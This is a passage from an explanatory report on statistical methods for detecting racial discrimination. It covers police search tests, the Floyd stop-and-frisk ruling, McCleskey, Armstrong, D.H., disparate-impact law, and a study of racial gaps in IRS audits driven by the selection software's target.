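Shea's own method examines each officer separately and lets the officer's threshold vary from stop to stop. It compares stops made at different hours and on different days, when the mix of drivers changes but, he assumes, the officer's preferences do not. He must also assume that the threshold doesn't depend on other driver traits he cannot see. For example, an officer who dislikes facial tattoos would look racially biased if tattoos were more common in one race.

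Shea applied the method to the 50 Nashville officers who made the most searches between 2010 and 2019, and six failed the test at the 5 per cent level. Some of the six may be unbiased, because up to two or three unbiased officers in 50 could fail by chance in one round of testing, and the six come from two sets of estimates. The results also do not show that the other 44 were unbiased, because the test can miss bias when the data are too limited.

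### Requiring both tests to agree

One of the North Carolina authors later helped develop a simpler test. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) criticised the threshold test because the data alone cannot determine its results, which also depend on the exact form of the model. Their robust outcome test finds bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

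The test assumes that if all stopped drivers were sorted by their chance of carrying contraband, the share from one group would rise steadily or fall steadily from the lowest chance to the highest.

To prove this, suppose that officers search group B more often than group A and have a lower hit rate for B, but that the search threshold for B is the same as for A or higher. Group B must then be either less risky or more risky than group A.

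- If B is less risky, a smaller share of its drivers is above any given threshold, and a higher threshold for B would make the share smaller still. Officers would therefore not search B more often.
- If B is more risky, its drivers above any given threshold are more likely to be guilty on average, and a higher threshold for B would only increase this. Officers would therefore not find less on B.

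Both possibilities contradict the records, so B's threshold must be lower. A researcher does not need to know which group is riskier.

The assumption fails when one group's risk is much easier to judge than the other's, as in force 2 in the table of imaginary police forces. There, the robust test would indicate bias against the wrong group. To find out how often such cases arise in practice, Gaebler and Goel estimated each person's risk using data on loans, bail decisions, police searches and law students' bar exam results. The assumption held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. The robust test was almost always either right or inconclusive, while the plain outcome test often indicated bias against the group that the simulated officials had favoured.

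They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated bias against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. Random noise alone would have produced findings of bias against Black people in only about 14 agencies, and against white people in about 14. The plain outcome test suggested bias against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

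Gaebler and Goel could not check their assumption in California, because the forms lack the details needed to estimate each person's risk. Their results therefore depend on evidence from similar police data, in which the assumption roughly held. The test also does not measure how severe bias is, and it often misses moderate bias when one group is much more likely than the other to carry contraband. For example, the test would be inconclusive in Raleigh, because officers there searched Black drivers more often and also found contraband in a larger share of those searches.

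Simoiu and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold may be justified in heavily policed areas, where a search takes less effort, but Gaebler and Goel warn that comparing drivers only within each neighbourhood can conceal bias. If officers search on weaker suspicion in neighbourhoods where many Black people live, but treat everyone within each neighbourhood alike, such a comparison will not reveal the difference. Whether that pattern is unfair depends on how one judges disparate impact, in which a practice burdens one group more than another, intentionally or not. Courts have considered similar questions, including in the litigation over stop-and-frisk in New York.

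### Who gets into the records

All these analyses start with people the police have already stopped. If officers stop Black drivers on weaker grounds, that bias is in the data before anyone calculates a search rate.

Suppose officers stop 1,000 white drivers for dangerous driving and search 50 of them. They stop 1,000 Black drivers for the same reason and search 50. They then stop another 1,000 Black drivers over trivial faults, such as a dim number-plate light, and search ten. The search rate is 5 per cent for white drivers and 3 per cent for Black drivers, so the benchmark test suggests that officers favoured Black drivers. The unnecessary stops lowered the search rate for Black drivers by increasing the number stopped, and the robust test could not detect bias against them either.

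This probably happens in practice. In one set of police data that Gaebler and Goel used, stopped white pedestrians were more likely to carry contraband than stopped Black pedestrians. They attribute this to discrimination in the decision to stop. Shea cites Knox and colleagues, who conclude that researchers can isolate the effect of race on later decisions from stop records alone only if the errors from biased stops and from unrecorded differences happen to cancel out.

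Testing the stops themselves is harder, because researchers need to know who could have been stopped. That group might be residents, people present in the daytime, or people weighted by time spent outdoors. Researchers have estimated the mix of drivers on the road from the drivers not at fault in two-car crashes and from stops based on radar or cameras. Others have compared stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers cannot easily see a driver's race. Each method gives only a rough measure of the people the police did not stop.

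The records also don't show whether there was contraband in cars that officers stopped but did not search. Random searches would provide this missing information, as random audits do for tax authorities, but the police need evidence to search someone.

### When software sets the threshold

An AI system that chose which cars to search would remove some of these difficulties. An auditor could read its threshold as a number in a settings file. If the system scored every passing car and the operator kept the scores, the log would include the cars it let through as well as those it flagged.

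Applying one threshold to everyone can still produce a double standard if the scores are wrong in different ways for different groups. Gaebler and Goel discuss a bank that uses one lending threshold but underestimates how often one group repays, so it unintentionally holds that group to a higher standard. Similarly, if software gave drivers in group B a score of 10 per cent when their true chance of carrying contraband was 5 per cent, police using a search threshold of 10 per cent would search them at a true chance of only 5 per cent.

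An auditor could look for this error by comparing each group's hit rate among cars whose scores only just passed the threshold. This comparison of borderline cases is very hard to make with human officers. It would work with the software as long as officers searched every car it flagged. The auditor would need about 430 borderline searches in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

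Accurate scores can still be unfair if the software ignores useful information. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which American lenders justified refusing loans to racial minorities by disregarding signs that individual applicants were creditworthy. Suppose 1,000 drivers live in a mainly Black neighbourhood. A detailed assessment would give 750 of them a 2 per cent chance of carrying contraband and 250 a 42 per cent chance. Software that looked only at the neighbourhood would give all 1,000 a score of 12 per cent, which is correct on average.

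With a threshold of 10 per cent, officers would search all 1,000 people and find contraband on about 120. With the detailed assessment, they would search 250 people and find contraband on about 105. An auditor who compared the scores with the results would find the scores accurate. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to ask what other information about the drivers the software could have used.

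## Stop-and-frisk in New York and statistics as proof in court

Unlike a researcher, a judge has to decide who wins even when a statistical result is unclear. *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) covered about 4.4 million stops by the New York City Police Department (NYPD). For nearly all of them, the only evidence was a form the officer had filled in.

American police may briefly stop someone in the street if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning a suspicion of crime based on facts they can state. They may then frisk the person (pat down their clothes) if they reasonably suspect the person is armed and dangerous. The plaintiffs, Black and Hispanic people whom officers had stopped, claimed that officers often lacked reasonable suspicion, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. They also claimed that officers chose people by race, violating the Fourteenth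 Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. They wanted court orders to change police practice, not money, so Judge Shira Scheindlin heard the case without a jury.

Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, pointed out that trying every stop separately would take many judges several lifetimes. The nine-week trial included testimony on 19 stops of twelve people. She found that nine of the stops were unlawful and that in five others only the frisk was unlawful. The plaintiffs failed to prove their claims about the remaining five. For the other 4.4 million stops, she had to rely on statistics.

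### Counting unlawful stops from the forms

According to an earlier ruling from the same court, S.D.N.Y. (2011), the NYPD had revised its stop form, the UF-250, to settle a previous lawsuit over racial profiling. Officers ticked boxes on the front to show why they had made the stop, and could tick additional circumstances, such as the time of day, on the back. The plaintiffs' expert, Columbia professor Jeffrey Fagan, used these boxes to estimate how many stops lacked reasonable suspicion.

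Fagan assumed that officers had filled out every form accurately. He treated three of the boxes on the front as enough by themselves to justify a stop: "casing" a victim or location, apparent drug dealing and apparent violent crime. Other reasons on the front, such as "furtive movements" or a suspicious bulge, were enough only if the officer had also ticked another box. A single box on the back was not enough.

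| Boxes the officer ticked | Did Fagan count the stop as unjustified? |
|---|---|
| Casing only | No |
| Furtive movements only | Yes |
| High crime area only | Yes |
| Furtive movements and high crime area | No |
| "Other" only | No, he set it aside for lack of information |

By these rules, about 220,000 stops appeared unjustified, or 6.4 per cent of the 3.4 million that did not begin with a radio call. The city argued that such a small share could not prove a policy of unlawful stops. Scheindlin replied that about 200,000 wrongful stops were a serious harm in themselves, and that the true number was probably much higher.

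Her main reason was that the forms gave only the officer's account, and officers could tick boxes out of habit. They ticked "high crime area" on about 55 per cent of forms whether the local crime rate was high or low. Stops were 22 per cent more likely to end in an arrest when the officer had not ticked that box, and 18 per cent more likely when the officer had not ticked "furtive movements". During one three-month period, Officer Edgar Gonzalez ticked the same four boxes on 99 per cent of his forms. One of them was "casing", so Fagan's method would have counted nearly all his stops as justified.

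The share of stops that Fagan classed as unjustified fell from 6.5 per cent in 2004–2009 to 4.4 per cent between 2010 and mid-2012. The city's experts saw a steady improvement in how officers used stops, but Scheindlin thought officers might simply have learned to fill in the forms better. Between 2004 and 2009, officers ticked more boxes on average, while the share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1 to 36 per cent.

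She concluded that the flaws in the database all led to an undercount of unjustified stops. The total was probably too low, but some errors could have raised it. An officer with good grounds for a stop might have ticked only one box, and Fagan would have counted that stop as unjustified.

The results of the stops support her conclusion. Officers took no further action after 88 per cent of them. They frisked 2.3 million people and found a weapon on 1.5 per cent. This low hit rate suggests that officers' suspicions were usually weak, although it does not prove that any particular stop was unlawful, because reasonable suspicion can turn out to be mistaken.

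### Two benchmarks for race

In 2011 and 2012, 87 per cent of the people officers stopped were Black or Hispanic. To decide whether this showed bias, the court needed a benchmark, an estimate of what the share would have been if race had played no part. The answer depends heavily on the benchmark, as a rough calculation from the figures in the case shows.

| Benchmark | Black and Hispanic share | Stops of Black and Hispanic people relative to the benchmark, compared with everyone else |
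|---|---|---|
| City residents, 2010 | 52% | 6.2 times as many |
| Known crime suspects | 83% | 1.4 times as many |
| Known suspects in violent crimes | 90% | 0.7 times as many |

Fagan accounted for local crime rates as well as local population, because the police send more officers to areas with more crime. His statistical models estimated the number of stops in each precinct, and later in each census tract, while holding constant the crime rate, the number of officers on patrol, and social and economic conditions. The racial makeup of an area predicted the number of stops better than its crime rate did. Within areas, officers were also more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even in places with little crime or mostly white residents.

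The city's experts, Dennis Smith and Robert Purtell, instead used victims' descriptions of the race of crime suspects. They reasoned that unbiased officers would stop members of each group in proportion to its share of offenders.

Scheindlin rejected this because most of the people whom officers stopped had apparently done nothing wrong. If officers stop innocent people without regard to race, the people they stop should resemble the area's innocent population, not its criminals. Only 13 per cent of stops involved someone who matched a specific suspect's description. The suspect data was also incomplete. Even after the city's experts added arrest records, they knew the offender's race in only about 63 per cent of crimes. Suspicion of serious property crimes accounted for a quarter of all stops, but the experts knew the offender's race in only 22 per cent of those crimes.

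Smith suggested that some of the people officers released might have been about to commit a crime. Asked whether law-abiding Black people were more likely than law-abiding white people to behave suspiciously, he said that this was "the evidence from the stop patterns". This argument was circular because it used the disputed stops as evidence that officers had been right to make them.

Her criticism of the city's benchmark is convincing, but it doesn't show that Fagan's was exact. The people on a street at midnight may differ from those who live there. Innocent people who fear the police may also look more nervous than others, as Simoiu and colleagues suggested about drivers. The city offered no evidence that such differences were large enough to explain the gap.

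Scheindlin also considered the results of stops. After Fagan adjusted for other factors, the odds that a stop led to an arrest or a summons were 8 per cent lower for Black people than for white people. Officers found weapons in 1.0 per cent of stops of Black people and 1.4 per cent of stops of white people. Infra-marginality could distort these averages, but officers stopped Black people more often and found something less often, a combination that counts as evidence of a lower threshold under Gaebler and Goel's later test.

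### Proof of intent

Under the Constitution, the plaintiffs had to prove that officials acted at least partly because of race. A racial disparity was not enough, even if officials knew that one group would suffer more. Scheindlin accepted Fagan's figures as proof of the effect on Black and Hispanic people, but her finding of intent also relied on witnesses and documents.

Police managers had told officers to stop "the right people". Joseph Esposito, the department's highest-ranking uniformed officer, acknowledged that this meant Black and Hispanic people aged 14 to 20 for whom there was reasonable suspicion. Scheindlin found that officers were choosing whom to stop partly by race, because other people of the same race appeared in crime reports. The city had argued in its defence that the people stopped were racially similar to the suspects. She concluded that the two groups were similar because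 the police had used the suspect data to decide whom to stop.

Senior officials had also ignored warnings. In 1999 New York's attorney general published a study led by Fagan in which 15 per cent of the stop forms reviewed did not meet the legal test. The police went on to increase stops from about 97,000 in 2002 to 686,000 in 2011, while crime fell.

Scheindlin attributed much of this increase to Compstat, the NYPD's system for managing commanders by results. At weekly meetings, senior officials questioned commanders about local crime figures and, sometimes, about low numbers of stops. Officials testified that they also discussed the quality of stops, but Esposito said this mainly meant making stops in the right places at the right times. In a 2008 survey of retired senior officers, those who had served under Compstat rated the pressure to increase stops 2.2 points higher, on a ten-point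 scale, than those who had left before it began. The NYPD already held commanders accountable for results, but it did not include unlawful stops among them.

### Monitoring since the ruling

Scheindlin ordered changes to police policy, a trial of body cameras and the appointment of an independent monitor. In October 2013 an appeals court suspended her orders, and the city's chief lawyer, Michael Cardozo, asked it to vacate both of her rulings. The city dropped its appeal the next year, under a new mayor, and the monitoring began.

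Recorded stops fell by more than 90 per cent from their peak, then rose to 26,400 in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *New NYPD committee to study racial disparities in street stops*. The court monitor now checks whether samples of these stops were lawful. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) describes a sample of 603 stops and reports that the specialized units, which look for crime on their own initiative, missed nearly every target for 2025. In these units, 69 per cent of frisks and 62 per cent of searches met the legal standard, according to ABC Color's *Unidades de Policía de Nueva York realizan detenciones inconstitucionales, según informe* (2026).

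These audits depend on the NYPD's records. ProPublica's *Despite Court Order, NYPD Failed to Properly Monitor Stop-and-Frisks by Aggressive Unit* reported that the department had not properly reviewed more than 2,000 stops by one specialized unit. The monitor had estimated that 59 per cent of that unit's stops, searches and frisks were lawful, and told the court that the true rate was "likely lower". The precinct supervisors who first review stops approve nearly all of them, including unlawful ones.

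Officers also leave some stops unrecorded. Unreported stops are one of three subjects in *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (CUNY ISLG, 2025), a City University of New York study that is part of the court-ordered reforms. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) put the number at almost 10,000 for 2025. If these are additional to the 26,400 recorded stops, more than a quarter of all stops went unrecorded.

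Fagan's method could not have detected unreported stops, because it sampled only from recorded ones. An officer who knows that a stop was unlawful has the strongest reason not to report it, so the records probably overstate the share of stops that were lawful.

The department has since appointed a committee on racial disparities. Its adviser is Sharad Goel, who helped develop the threshold test and the robust outcome test for traffic stops.

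### A pattern and one man's death sentence

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Floyd*, who wanted to change a practice, Warren McCleskey wanted to overturn his own death sentence. A Georgia jury had convicted McCleskey, who was Black, of armed robbery and of murdering a white police officer. His evidence, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), was a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s by the law professor David Baldus and colleagues. They calculated how often each combination of defendant's and victim's race led to a death sentence.

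| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Murders of white people might have been worse in other ways, for example by involving a robbery. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, Baldus still estimated that killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 32 per cent. This figure is for the victim's race. The defendant's race made little difference in the same model, with a multiplier of 1.1, although the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* attributes the 4.3 to the races of both defendant and victim.

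The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. He reasoned that each jury is different and weighs many facts about one crime and one defendant, so a statewide pattern revealed little about McCleskey's jury.

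The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring and jury selection. Powell distinguished those cases because an employer or a jury commissioner can explain a disparity, whereas courts do not make jurors justify their verdicts. He also held that because the justice system depends on discretion, a court needs exceptionally clear proof before inferring that someone has abused it. The Court rejected the argument that the disparity made Georgia's death penalty system cruel and unusual under the Eighth Amendment. Powell feared that accepting it would open every kind of sentence to similar challenges.

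Justice William Brennan's dissent used the study to estimate McCleskey's own chances of a death sentence. Among crimes about as serious as his, juries imposed death in 34 per cent of cases with white victims and 14 per cent of cases with Black victims. If the crimes were otherwise alike, the victim's race made the difference in 20 of every 34 death sentences for killing a white person, or 59 per cent.

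Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and 59 per cent would meet that standard. However, the figure is the same for all 34 defendants, and nobody can identify the 14 whom juries would have sentenced to death anyway. A court that relied on the figure would have to overturn all 34 sentences or none. Powell later said this was the vote he most wished he had cast differently. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991.

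### Evidence needed to obtain the data

A defendant may also need the government's records before he can calculate anything. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles claimed that federal prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. They asked for the prosecutors' records and their criteria for taking cases.

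The Supreme Court refused by eight votes to one, holding that defendants must first produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but did not. The list of 24 cases identified no such people. The Court also rejected the assumption that people of all races commit every crime equally often, noting that more than 90 per cent of people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black.

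With a benchmark of 90 per cent, 24 Black defendants in a row would occur by chance about one time in twelve, which is weak evidence of bias. But that benchmark comes from people whom prosecutors had already chosen, so it could reflect the bias the defendants wanted to investigate. Evidence about people whom prosecutors did not charge was mostly in the government's files. The decision therefore required defendants to produce some of the evidence they needed the files to find.

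Since 2015, federal appeals courts in Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco have made it easier to obtain records about police conduct, because the police are not owed the special deference that prosecutors receive. Scheindlin also distinguished *Armstrong*, noting that Fagan's analysis allowed for racial differences in crime and that plaintiffs usually do not have to identify a similar person whom officials treated better.

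### Making the government explain the gap

The European Court of Human Rights took nearly the opposite approach in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava complained that officials had sent them to "special schools" for children with learning disabilities. In Ostrava, 50.3 per cent of Roma pupils went to such schools, compared with 1.8 per cent of others, so a Roma child was about 27 times as likely to attend one.

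A smaller panel of the court had rejected the complaint in 2006, mainly because the rules did not mention ethnicity and the children's placements followed psychological tests. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by thirteen votes to four. It held that reliable and significant statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, roughly what American lawyers call disparate impact. The government must then show that something unrelated to ethnicity caused the difference, and the applicants need not prove intent.

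The Czech government cited the tests and the parents' consent. The court doubted that the tests were fair to Roma children, and held that parents could not give up their children's right to equal treatment. It found, without examining individual cases, that all eighteen children had suffered discrimination, because the system had treated Roma children as a group unfairly. The court accepted that some of the eighteen might have gone to a special school even under a fair system. Powell had not accepted such a possibility, but the remedy here was €4,000 for each child rather than the reversal of a criminal sentence.

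The rulings differ partly because the claimants wanted the statistics to prove different things.

| What the claimants wanted to prove | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Officers often made unlawful stops | *Floyd* | Proved, mainly from the forms |
| Officials intended to treat races differently | *Floyd* | Proved, from statistics and testimony |
| Race affected one man's sentence | *McCleskey* | Not proved |
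| A court should order prosecutors to release records | *Armstrong* | Refused, for lack of a comparison |
| Each child suffered discrimination | *D.H.* | Proved, because the government could not explain the gap |

A court can order a change to a practice without anyone identifying which of 4.4 million stops were unlawful, but a person who wants a court to reverse a decision in their own case usually has to show that the problem affected them.

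### How the law has changed

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel explain in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that the American Constitution does not generally prohibit disparate impact. Legislatures have prohibited it in particular areas, including employment, housing and credit. In a typical case, the plaintiff shows that a policy burdens one group more than another, and the defendant must then justify the policy. Even if the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would work equally well with a smaller disparity.

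California went further in criminal cases. Its Racial Justice Act, which took effect in 2021, allows a defendant to challenge a charge, conviction or sentence without proving intentional discrimination. One way is to show that he received a harsher sentence than similar defendants of other races, and that courts in the same county more often impose harsher sentences on people of his race. He can also point to differences based on the victim's race, as McCleskey did. He may use statistics even if they are not statistically significant. Prosecutors can defeat the claim by giving race-neutral reasons for the difference.

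The Act also makes it easier to obtain records than *Armstrong* does. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a California appeals court held that a defendant need only offer a plausible factual basis for thinking a violation might have occurred. A later amendment extended the Act in stages to people already convicted.

The federal government has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many police forces. Private citizens already could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules, because the Supreme Court had ruled against such lawsuits in *Alexander v. Sandoval*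 (2001). The change therefore removed the main way to enforce them against police forces.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private lawsuits over jobs and housing can continue. In May 2025, weeks after the order, a federal judge in California let plaintiffs proceed on behalf of a large group with their claim that Workday's job-screening software disadvantages older applicants. Cities can also pass their own laws. In 2013 the New York City Council passed a bill to let people sue over police profiling by showing either intent or disparate impact.

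### The case for and against proof by numbers

*Floyd* gives some support to judges who distrust statistics. Depending on the benchmark, officers stopped Black and Hispanic people six times as often as others or less often than others. The judge therefore had to choose between experts on a question that researchers still dispute. She preferred Fagan partly because Purtell had confused two of his tables in court and admitted the mistake only the next day. In its order, the Trump administration raises a different objection, that organisations will make decisions by race to avoid a disparity that could lead to a lawsuit.

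However, requiring proof of intent in each case assumes that the decision-maker's intent can be discovered. Witnesses could describe the instructions that officers in New York received, but McCleskey could not question his jurors. A person flagged by an enforcement system that gives no reason is in a similar position to McCleskey. If the designers did not set out to discriminate, there may be no intent to find, even if the software consistently treats one group worse. Statistics may then be that person's only evidence, at least until the law requires a stated reason. People whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud argued that the law should require one.

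Software also offers evidence that McCleskey could not obtain. A court cannot make a jury decide a case again with a victim of a different race, but an agency can run a paired test on its software to see whether race changed the result for one person. The test would be less useful if the software never received the person's race but used related information, such as an address, because the tester would have to decide which of those details to change.

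A court could also ask whether a better rule was available, without requiring proof of intent. Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022 and used the recorded details to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. They found rules for choosing whom to search that would have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. They caution that the results illustrate a method and are not enough to prove illegal discrimination in court.

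Either approach requires access to the system and its records. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American legal actions over discrimination by algorithms and identifies barriers to information and missing data on race as two of the main problems. If courts apply *Armstrong*'s rule to enforcement software, defendants will need evidence about the people the software left alone before they can see the logs that list those people.

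## Tax audits in the United States: unequal rates and random checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, has evidence unavailable to police forces because it also audits about 14,000 randomly chosen taxpayers each year. Researchers combined these random audits with the agency's ordinary records to study why the IRS audits Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of everyone else.

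A tax audit is an enforcement action by the IRS against a taxpayer. The taxpayer has to show that the return was accurate, usually by sending documents, and must pay any shortfall the IRS finds.

### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS received about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014 and chose about 781,000 of them, or one in 190, for ordinary audits, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The IRS keeps most of its selection methods secret so that taxpayers cannot manipulate them. Some programs rank returns by signs of unpaid tax of any kind, while others look for a particular type of error.

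Many of the audits are of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The credit supports workers on low and middle incomes, and the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and up to $6,143 for one with three or more. To claim for a child, the taxpayer must usually be a relative and must live with the child for more than half the year. About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed the credit, and the IRS audited them more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

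A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It checks returns against government data such as child custody and birth records, applies a set of rules and calculates risk scores. No examiner reviews its selections. The IRS conducts nearly all EITC audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of them it holds the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer does not reply in time, the IRS generally denies the claim.

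Judging whether the software chooses well is difficult because audit records cover only the returns that somebody chose to check. Tax cheats whom the software had ranked too low would not appear in them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects records of police searches of cars.

Even audit results are an imperfect measure of whether a return was correct. Elzayn and colleagues point out that people who do not answer an audit letter may still be entitled to the credit, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The IRS therefore probably records some errors because the taxpayer did not reply, not because the claim was wrong.

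### Random audits as ground truth

The National Research Program avoids the selective labels problem by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, whatever their risk scores. The IRS stratifies the sample by dividing taxpayers into types and drawing at random within each. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas most ordinary audits cover only a few issues. Between 2010 and 2014 the program audited 71,878 returns, or about one return in 10,000 each year. These made up about 2 per cent of all audits.

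Random audits burden the people selected so that everyone else can benefit. Someone whose return is correct may have to find records for nearly every entry and gets nothing in exchange. Audits of any kind can strain low-income households' finances while the IRS holds their refunds, and can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. The IRS could reduce the burden by checking only one entry on each return, but it would then not know the total tax each person owed, which is needed to judge the selection software.

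Random audits are good at finding common errors. About a quarter of EITC spending goes to claims that do not meet the rules, so a few thousand audits find many errors, but a sample of that size would usually miss very rare ones.

Random audits also cannot expose targeted abuse, because they show what taxpayers did, not why the IRS chose to audit somebody. The researchers' data on how the IRS chose EITC returns left out referrals from whistleblowers and law enforcement, which a person can use to direct an audit at somebody else. Such referrals account for a very small share of EITC audits.

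### Inferring race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. Their method starts with the odds that any American is Black and multiplies them by a factor for each of the three. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are roughly 0.14 to 1. Suppose a person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in that neighbourhood. The odds rise 24-fold to about 3.3 to 1, or a 77 per cent chance that the person is Black.

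This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated, which is not strictly true. The researchers repeated the analysis using neighbourhood alone and got similar results.

They then estimated the audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each return between the groups, so that a person with a 77 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. If *b* is the chance that a taxpayer is Black, and *Y* is 1 for people whom the IRS audited and 0 for everyone else, then

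audit rate for Black taxpayers = sum of *b* × *Y* ÷ sum of *b*

audit rate for other taxpayers = sum of (1 − *b*) × *Y* ÷ sum of (1 − *b*).

This gives audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method fits a straight line to the audit rate as *b* increases and compares the line's values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, which gives a gap of 1.34 points.

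The true gap probably lies between the two. The first method understates it if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same *b*. The second overstates it if people with distinctively Black names or in mainly Black neighbourhoods face more audits for reasons other than race, such as low income. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which often include race, and found that both conditions held. Black taxpayers therefore faced audits at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

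The researchers found similar gaps in four other tax years, and voter records from six more states supported the method. They also cite a separate working paper, on residents of tax-subsidised apartments, that confirmed the gap.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited about 3.0 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent of others. By the researchers' main calculation, this difference explains 70 to 73 per cent of the overall gap, although other reasonable methods give anything from 32 to 83 per cent. The gap was widest among unmarried men claiming dependents, with an audit rate more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

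### Comparing audit rates with unpaid tax

Black claimants might face more audits because they underpay more. Ordinary audit results cannot settle the question, but Elzayn and colleagues combined them with the random audits. For each racial group and each level of unpaid tax, they calculated

chance of an audit = group's audit rate × share of its audited members at that level ÷ share of all its members at that level.

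Ordinary audits give a group's audit rate and the share of audited members who underpaid by a given amount, while random audits give the share of all members who did. If the IRS audits 1 per cent of a group, and people who underpaid by about $5,000 make up 20 per cent of those it audits but 5 per cent of the group, those people have a 4 per cent chance of an audit.

Black claimants underpaid more in general, but at every level of unpaid tax they were more likely than other claimants to be audited. One weakness of this comparison is that ordinary audits can miss unpaid tax because they do not cover the whole return. This would distort the comparison between races only if audits missed more for one group than for another.

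Since the software does not use race, the gap is a disparate impact, not different treatment of identical returns. Elzayn and colleagues looked for its cause by changing what the software selected for.

### What the selection model tries to find

The researchers treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as a small population in which they knew everyone's true tax bill. They ranked them in different ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent of each ranking, to match the real audit rate. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no tax agency could know in advance. Two others used predictions from a machine-learning model that had largely the same information as the IRS.

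| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax found | Audits finding unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Most unpaid tax (true amount) | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 100% |
| Most unpaid tax (predicted) | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 90% |
| Largest credit overclaims (true amount) | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 100% |
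| Largest credit overclaims (predicted) | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 89% |

The simulations selected Black claimants less often than other claimants when the aim was to find unpaid tax of any kind, but about twice as often or more when the aim was to find people who had claimed too much in refundable credits. The second aim produced audit rates close to the real ones, and public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for these credits. The IRS's choice of target therefore probably explains much of the gap in audit rates.

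The two targets lead to audits of different people because claimants make different kinds of mistakes. About 27 per cent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 per cent of others. A wrongly claimed child makes the credit much too large. Lower marriage rates may partly explain the difference, since someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim for that child.

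The largest underpayments mostly come from people who run a business and hide much of its income. Someone who earns $120,000, reports $20,000 and receives a $3,000 credit owes tax on the unreported $100,000, but a model limited to credits counts only the $3,000. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1 per cent who hid the most business income.

The share of audits that find an error would not reveal this difference. When the software predicted dollar amounts, 90 per cent of audits found unpaid tax under one target and 89 per cent under the other, yet the racial pattern reversed. An agency that judged its software by this rate would think the two targets equally good. Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if the software predicted the dollars overclaimed or the chance of finding an overclaim above a set amount. They found no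 evidence that this choice explained the gap, and the kind of error the software looked for mattered more. Earlier work that they cite had found that such a choice can change how audits are distributed across income groups.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. A simulation that assumed perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in reality. The rest may come from prediction errors that differ by race. For example, the IRS uses birth records to help judge whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the records of children whom Black taxpayers claimed were much more likely to lack information about the father.

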